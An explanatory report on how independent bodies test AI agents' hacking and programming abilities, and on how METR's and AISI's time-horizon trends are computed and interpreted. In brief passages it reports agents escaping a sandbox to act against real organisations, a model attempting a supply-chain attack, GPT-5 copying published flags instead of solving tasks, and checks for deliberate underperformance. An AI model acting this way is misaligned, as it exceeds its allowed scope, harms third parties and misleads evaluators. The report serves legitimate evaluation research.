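# Independent cyber and software-engineering evaluations of AI: what the measured gains show and why they are hard to generalise

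## Who tests AI systems on hacking and programming, and how does a test work?

In an independent cyber or software-engineering evaluation, an organisation other than a model's developer tests how well the model can break into computer systems, or write and repair programs. The models are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, working as agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines agents as AI systems that can "plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks". In these tests, an agent is usually a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the output and chooses the next command.

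The evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); two non-profit research organisations, METR and Epoch AI; the security firm Irregular; and Lyptus Research, a very small group in Sydney. Their results are relevant to decisions about risk. For example, METR used programming tests in its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to argue that six more months of development along the existing trend would probably not produce a model able to automate AI research.

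### One attempt, from instruction to score

In a capture-the-flag task, the solver proves that a hack has worked by producing a hidden string, the flag. For example, an evaluator might build a small website for booking meeting rooms and leave a mistake in it. The search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, which holds the administrator's password. The administrator's page displays the flag. The evaluator gives the agent the site's address and tells it to find the flag, without mentioning the search box.

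The attempt takes place in a sandbox, a group of virtual machines that should have no route to any other network. One machine runs the booking site and another gives the agent a command line and some standard hacking tools. Sandboxes can fail, and in 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software it relies on.

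A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to software, called a scaffold or harness, that runs the commands it writes. The scaffold first sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a command, such as a request for the site's front page. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the record of the attempt, and sends the record back to the model for the next command. A capable model might spend ten rounds exploring the site, trigger a database error by putting a quotation mark in the search box, and spend another twenty rounds using that error to get the password. On longer tasks, the record can grow beyond what the model can read at once, and some scaffolds then compress it.

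Every round uses tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and the evaluator caps the total. This cap, called the token budget, varies widely between tests. Lyptus Research used two million tokens for its main results, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI assumed 2.5 million in the estimates quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million per attempt, its highest budget until then, because the interface it used to access the model made the scaffold use more tokens per action. When METR plots success against tokens, it counts every unfinished run as a failure, even if the agent was close to succeeding.

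If the agent finds the flag, it submits the string and a program compares it with the right answer. The test is easy to repeat at scale because nobody has to judge the quality of the hacking. However, the program does not check how the agent got the flag. When CAISI read the records of attempts at Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 getting the solution from the internet, in one case by downloading a published write-up and copying out the flag.

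Evaluators check programming tasks differently, by running tests on the agent's code. Suppose a calendar library treats 2100 as a leap year, which it is not. The agent gets a copy of the code, a user's complaint about a wrong date and an instruction to fix the fault. It finds and rewrites the rule that makes every fourth year a leap year, runs the library's own tests and submits. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check the dates that used to be wrong, and the others check that the rest of the library still works. The attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. Because these tests cover only a sample of the program's behaviour, a clumsy fix can pass. A sound fix can also fail if the tests depend on something the instructions left out.

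A model's output is partly random, so the same agent may capture a flag in one run and miss it in the next. Evaluators therefore repeat tasks. An agent that captures the flag in 3 of 10 attempts has a success rate of 30% on that task. The score on a task suite, the fixed set of tasks in the test, is commonly the average of these rates. With N tasks, k attempts at each and sᵢ successes on task i, this average is (1/N) Σ sᵢ/k. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, since three successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

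Some evaluators also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives a much higher figure. With a 30% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% across ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of them at least once. The average matters more if an attacker gets only one try, while the number solved at least once matters more if the attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences.

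Evaluators also summarise the same runs in other ways. AISI plots average success separately for each level of difficulty. CAISI pools several benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates how difficult the questions are and how able the test-takers are. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about ten times in eleven. METR and Lyptus Research convert success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated rate, usually 50%.

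### The evaluators

AISI is part of the British government and runs most of its hacking tests on its own material. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering subjects such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to carry out a long chain of attack steps. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has no power to compel developers to take part.

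Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI has published detailed assessments of Chinese models, among them the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares an open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download) with American models on general ability, hacking and safeguards. American developers take part in its evaluations voluntarily too. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who wanted CAISI to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes some way towards this. It states the benchmark, the number of attempts and the limit of 100 million tokens on the agencies' cyber range, and lists the ways in which that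 range is easier than a real network.

METR focuses on software. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks from three suites: HCAST, which ranges from general programming to cybersecurity; RE-Bench, which contains AI research problems; and SWAA, whose very short tasks can measure even old models' abilities. For most tasks, METR has completion times from contractors who did the work. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large numbers of free tokens from developers. With a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, one pass through the 170 tasks could use more than five billion, so this help is not trivial, even if most attempts use far less.

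Irregular, a commercial firm, specialises in testing how well models attack. In its FrontierCyber suite, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench contains long scenarios, and the Atomic Challenges isolate single skills such as evading defences. On cyber, Epoch AI compiles other people's measurements. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after sceptics accused the company of exaggerating what the model could do.

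Lyptus Research shows how little money can produce a widely read result. Its hacking study of April 2026 cost somewhat more than the $73,000 it had received in two grants, as Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* explains in an appeal for further funds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven benchmarks behind the study and a dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten security professionals helped to calibrate. (Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

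These organisations are more independent of the developers than they are of each other. Lyptus applied METR's method, and Joel Becker of METR recommended its grants. AISI is one of METR's donors, has run a study of token budgets with Irregular and tests models jointly with CAISI. AISI notes that its estimate of how fast hacking ability grows is close to METR's estimate for software. This agreement is some evidence for both estimates, because the tasks differ. But both rely on human completion times and the same kind of fitted trend, so a fault in that approach would affect both.

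### What "independent" guarantees

At a minimum, "independent" means that somebody other than the developer ran the test and calculated the score. Independent evaluators can still differ in what they know about the model and what they can publish. METR is unusually open about this. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, opens with a notice that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text (METR, 2026). The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice.

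METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions and softened no wording as a result. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". There is no sign that OpenAI used this right, but readers can't infer much from the absence of a damning report under such terms, since a developer could have blocked one.

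Another weakness is that outside testers depend on the developer for information. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If they were false, the measured score would be too low. An outside tester can do little to discover this alone, although METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning and found none.

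Irregular's position is more commercial. The firm says it "worked with OpenAI" to assess GPT-6 Astra, and thanks OpenAI in the report for its commitment to testing and security. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. It's unclear how incentives might bias the findings, because a developer may want its model to look safe or powerful, and a security firm has its own reasons to find the threat serious.

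Evaluators accept these terms because the alternative is to test less. A public model often refuses to write an attack, so testing it measures its refusals as well as its skill. For the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI had the system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most that the models could do. METR likewise received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Scores from such versions are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can extract from the public product, but they are the right ones for judging what would happen if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model. METR also occasionally tests released models without the developer, which avoids these terms but comes too late to inform the decision to release.

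The terms on which AI companies give outside evaluators access have been changing. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once described its work with companies as informal piloting and said it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators needed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six researchers received company computers and office space, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to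 publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the deal gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Both companies' arrangements concern risk and safety practices in general. Their value for test scores would be that outsiders could check the kind of assurance that METR previously had to take on trust.

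### What a score belongs to

Even with perfect access, an evaluator's result depends on the scaffold, token budget and task suite as well as the model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold, the model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated less than an hour, on a similar but not identical task set. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the first figure to 3 hours 28 minutes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on Lyptus's hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had five times as many tokens.

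In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the success rate on hard challenges rises from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. The tasks stayed the same, but each point averages the best models available at the time, and the scaffolding also changed. The best available combinations of model and scaffold therefore improved greatly within months, but the results don't show how much of that improvement came from the models.

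## How is a success rate turned into a time horizon, and what does METR's series show?

When an evaluator replaces a task suite with a harder one, success rates fall and the new scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing results as an amount of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to models going back to GPT-2, from 2019.

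### From human times to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, is to rewrite part of a program for a graphics processor so that the program tests trading strategies faster.

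Several people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. Attempts of one, two and four hours give a geometric mean of two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. According to METR (2026), using ordinary means would lengthen the task times by about 25%. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

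The agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR's web page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark from human performance. On the AI research problems of RE-Bench, the agent has to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

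Many of the tasks are similar, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which prevents one large group of similar tasks from dominating the result.

Longer tasks are harder for agents on average. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

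P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). METR writes the same curve with natural logarithms, so its slope parameter is b/ln 2, or about 1.44b.

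Maximum likelihood estimation finds, for each model separately, the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It does not use the model's release date. The exponential growth on METR's chart is therefore an empirical finding and not an assumption of the curve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### A worked example

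For a model with h = 12 hours and b = 0.41, values close to those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.41), or about 0.66. The predicted success rate is 40% on 24-hour tasks, 60% on six-hour tasks, 69% on three-hour tasks and 81% on one-hour tasks. Even on 15-minute tasks, it is 91%.

The 80% horizon is the length at which P(success) is 0.8. The odds at that point are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. This gives b × log₂(h/t) = 1.386, and so:

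80% horizon = h/2^(1.386/b)

With b = 0.41, the exponent is 3.38 and 2^3.38 is about 10.4. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 12 hours divided by 10.4, or about 69 minutes. Headlines could accurately give the same model a horizon of 12 hours or of little more than an hour, depending on which success rate they use.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, b. If b stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow by the same factor. Suppose instead that an earlier model had a 50% horizon of one hour and a steeper slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. From that model to the 12-hour model, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold but the 80% horizon grew less than sixfold. If the models came out a year apart, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 4.8 months. An evaluator who reported the 50% rate would therefore describe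 noticeably faster progress than one who reported the 80% rate from the same test results.

In the original data, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (every 204 days, compared with 207) but was four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter. The wider gap could mean that the newest models have improved more on hard tasks than in reliability on moderate ones, but it could also come from the way the curve fits the data.

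A logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail trivial ones. Maximum likelihood fitting heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon and a longer 50% horizon. To measure this effect, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which brought the ratio between the two back to roughly four.

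METR also tried giving all models the same slope. It repeatedly left out a family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. Of the dozen or so kinds of curve it tried, the one with a shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, compared it with METR's usual method on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on all but one. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons necessarily grow at the same rate. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 then has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. So there is little evidence so far that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, and it's risky to draw strong conclusions from the gap between them for any one model.

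### How uncertain is one horizon?

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from the original set, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for their trend. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It mainly shows how much the horizon could have differed if METR had used other tasks of the same general kind.

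The intervals around METR's time-horizon estimates are wide. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note published by METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also saw little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

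These intervals don't account for uncertainty about the shape of the curve. When METR tried reasonable alternative curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. For the 50% horizon, this change is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in each direction. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so the published 50% horizons for the strongest models are more likely to be somewhat too high than too low.

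Errors partly cancel when one compares models. If a suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, those tasks raise the horizon of every model that can attempt them. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any single model.

### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made the curves too flat. The program maximised the likelihood minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, so a flatter curve could score higher than a steeper one that fitted the data slightly better. This technique, called regularisation, is a common way to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce, but here it biased the horizons.

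The direction of the bias depends on how much of the suite a model solves. If a strong model's results fix its curve at 70% success on two-hour tasks, a slope of 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of about 6.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 57 minutes. A penalty that reduces the slope to 0.45 pivots the curve around that fixed point, which raises the 50% horizon to about 7.4 hours and lowers the 80% horizon to about 52 minutes. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its fixed point lies below 50%, and flattening the curve reduces its 50% horizon.

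METR removed the effect by making the penalty negligible. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 80% horizons generally rose. Comparing an uncorrected figure with a corrected one can therefore hide a sizeable part of a real gain, or show a decline where there was none.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

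The table gives 50% horizons on METR's second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR published all but the last row in January 2026, before the correction. The last row, for Claude Opus 4.6, gives a value from after the correction and the interval that Lee (2026) reported in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Correction |
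|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 | before |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 | before |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 | before |
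| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 5 to 66 hours | after |

The apparent jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is hard to interpret because the correction came between them and their intervals overlap. Among corrected figures, Lee put GPT-5.2's horizon at half that of Opus 4.6, which was released two months later. He quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

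The long-term rise is much more certain than the size of the latest step. In Lee's rounded figures, all from after the correction, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The true horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, but the rise is rapid across that range, with a doubling time of 5.6 months at the low end and 3.5 months at the high end.

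### How fast is the growth?

To estimate a growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) each year.

In the first estimate, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year, or between 2.9 and 4.6 across the interval. METR recalculated the rate for three periods in January 2026. These figures also predate the March correction.

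| Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days on the first suite | about 3.6 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | about 6.9 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | none given | about 17 |

The figure for the longest period combines old and new measurements because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger suite. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 89 days raises the yearly growth factor almost fivefold.

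The error was significant for one model's score, but correcting it should lengthen these doubling times only slightly, by lowering the latest horizons more than the earliest. Before the correction, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove about a third of a doubling and lengthen the average doubling time by about 5%.

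Growth appears to have been faster since 2023 than before, but the evidence depends partly on METR's change of tasks. Kwa and colleagues already found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. On the second suite, the whole interval for models since 2023 is faster than the 196-day rate. On the first suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211 days, which includes 196. The 89-day figure is even weaker evidence of acceleration, because it rests on fewer models and because a period that begins shortly before a burst of progress will naturally show a high rate.

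Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives another reason for caution. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the results of 26 models and found it close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for these models than one that takes two minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the next factor of ten, to five hours, requires much more progress.

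GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and o1's, in December 2024, was 40 minutes. The series therefore crossed most of the flat stretch during 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect the tasks rather than an equally large gain in ability. This can't explain the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, because the relationship is close to linear in that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their results imply only that equal distances on METR's chart are not always equal improvements.

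The choice of period matters most when people extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work, which they define as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That horizon is about five doublings from the uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Models would reach it in mid-2028 with a doubling time of 196 days, in September 2027 with 131 days, and in February 2027 with 89 days. These dates assume that the trend continues unchanged and that month-long tasks differ from day-long ones only in length. The second assumption is doubtful because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

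METR has tested whether the trend is exponential, which would make it a straight line on the logarithmic chart. For the models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also considers an S-shaped trend a poor choice, because there is no slowdown in the data from which to estimate where growth would level off. This is a reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but growth could still level off later.

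### The update of November 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its series with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

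The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the previous suite, as well as more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities have continued to improve exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. It also says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original estimate was seven months. Four months is closer to METR's later figure for models since 2023.

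*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most specific numbers, which it attributes to the news site The Information. By this account, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase per year. These figures are third-hand and lack intervals, but they are plausible given the earlier series. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, doubling about every four months. This comparison is rough because the task suites differ.

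### Two common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon. Another might run for days without completing anything difficult. How long an agent runs depends on the scaffold, computer speed and token budget, none of which appears in the horizon formula.

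Adding more of the same work to a task does not make it a longer task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. In a typical long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each repair to a complex program reveals a new fault.

On the curve in the worked example, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails almost a third of tasks that take a person three hours and almost a fifth of those that take one hour, so the second misreading is to assume that it can do everything that takes a person less than 12 hours. These rates apply only to the kinds of software task in METR's suite. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the code well would often be faster.

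The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may do some of them reliably and others not at all. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around the 2 hours 17 minutes that it then gave as the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. In practice, repeated attempts would help mostly with the mixed third, and a user who knew which kinds of task the model can do could rely on it far more than a 50% average would justify.

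In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, objected to the reaction to Mythos Preview. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart based on it "does not address reliable performance". He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a company can safely delegate. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to detect. But the objection does not undermine the trend, because in the original data the 80% horizon grew as fast as the 50% horizon. This support is limited, since METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve and an error in the curve's shape affects both.

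Marcus also pointed out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Putting 99% into the formula gives the model in the worked example a horizon of about 18 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed curve. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite of 228. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero.

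## How much better have models become at short hacking tasks?

Models have improved rapidly at hacking, as METR found they had at software tasks. AISI has tested models on short hacking tasks since 2023, when the best models rarely completed tasks suited to someone new to the profession. By April 2026, one model succeeded in most of its attempts at tasks meant for specialists with more than ten years' experience.

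### AISI's narrow suite

AISI calls its capture-the-flag tasks the "narrow cyber suite" because each one tests specific skills, such as reverse engineering or exploiting a flaw in a program, in a self-contained setting. AISI usually repeats each task five or ten times.

The suite's four difficulty levels correspond to the experience a person would need. The table is based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The task counts are for a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models; the full suite had 96 tasks at the time.

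| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

These boundaries are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 defines an apprentice as someone with less than one year's experience. The expert score is also coarse because there are only eight expert tasks. If a model goes from never solving one of them to always solving it, its average rises by 12.5 percentage points.

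In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best models averaged 50%. That year, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert task.

The next large step came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025.

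The apprentice and expert figures come from tests with different token budgets. AISI's chart of the two easier levels starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2022, and every model on it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its chart of the two harder levels starts with models from August 2025, which could use up to 50 million. The larger budget makes the expert scores look better relative to the apprentice ones, but it can't explain the improvement on apprentice tasks, because every model had the same limit there.

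Better scaffolds can also raise scores. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent built on one leading model. The agent's success rate on a set of AISI's hacking tasks then rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with the same model and limit of 2.5 million tokens. Ordinary test scores therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could get from a model. The gain from the improved scaffold is still much smaller than the rise from under 9% to 50%.

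### From a doubling every 8 months to every 4.7

AISI also converts results on the narrow suite into time horizons using METR's method. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) focuses on the 80% horizon, which it estimates at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the 2.5-million-token cap AISI uses to keep models comparable.

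In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.) The first estimate implies that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and the second implies a factor of 5.9.

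Progress seems to have been faster since late 2024 than before, but the two estimates differ in too many ways to show by how much, and they do not mean that progress became twice as fast between November and February. The eight-month trend in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, when the 50% horizon was under ten minutes, so it includes almost two years before reasoning models. The 4.7-month trend leaves those years out. AISI also described eight months as an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time was probably shorter. The Trends Report relied on expert estimates of how long tasks take, while the later analysis used measured times for some of them.

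To check whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model, AISI removed each model in turn and refitted the trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. This is reassuring, because a trend fitted to a small number of models can easily depend on the first or the last. But the check can't reveal problems that affect all the models, such as wrong human completion times for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them.

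Two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed far above both trends. For comparison, if Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 39 minutes after half a year. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, so the trend itself was higher. But even a starting horizon three times as long would have reached only about two hours, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six of the longest tasks.

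AISI declined to call this a new trend, saying that the two models could be an isolated break from the earlier rate or part of a faster one. This caution seems right, because two models from the same month can show that the old trend's prediction for April 2026 was too low, but not how steeply a new trend would rise. Their horizons also have no reliable upper limit, because the suite contains no task longer than 12 hours.

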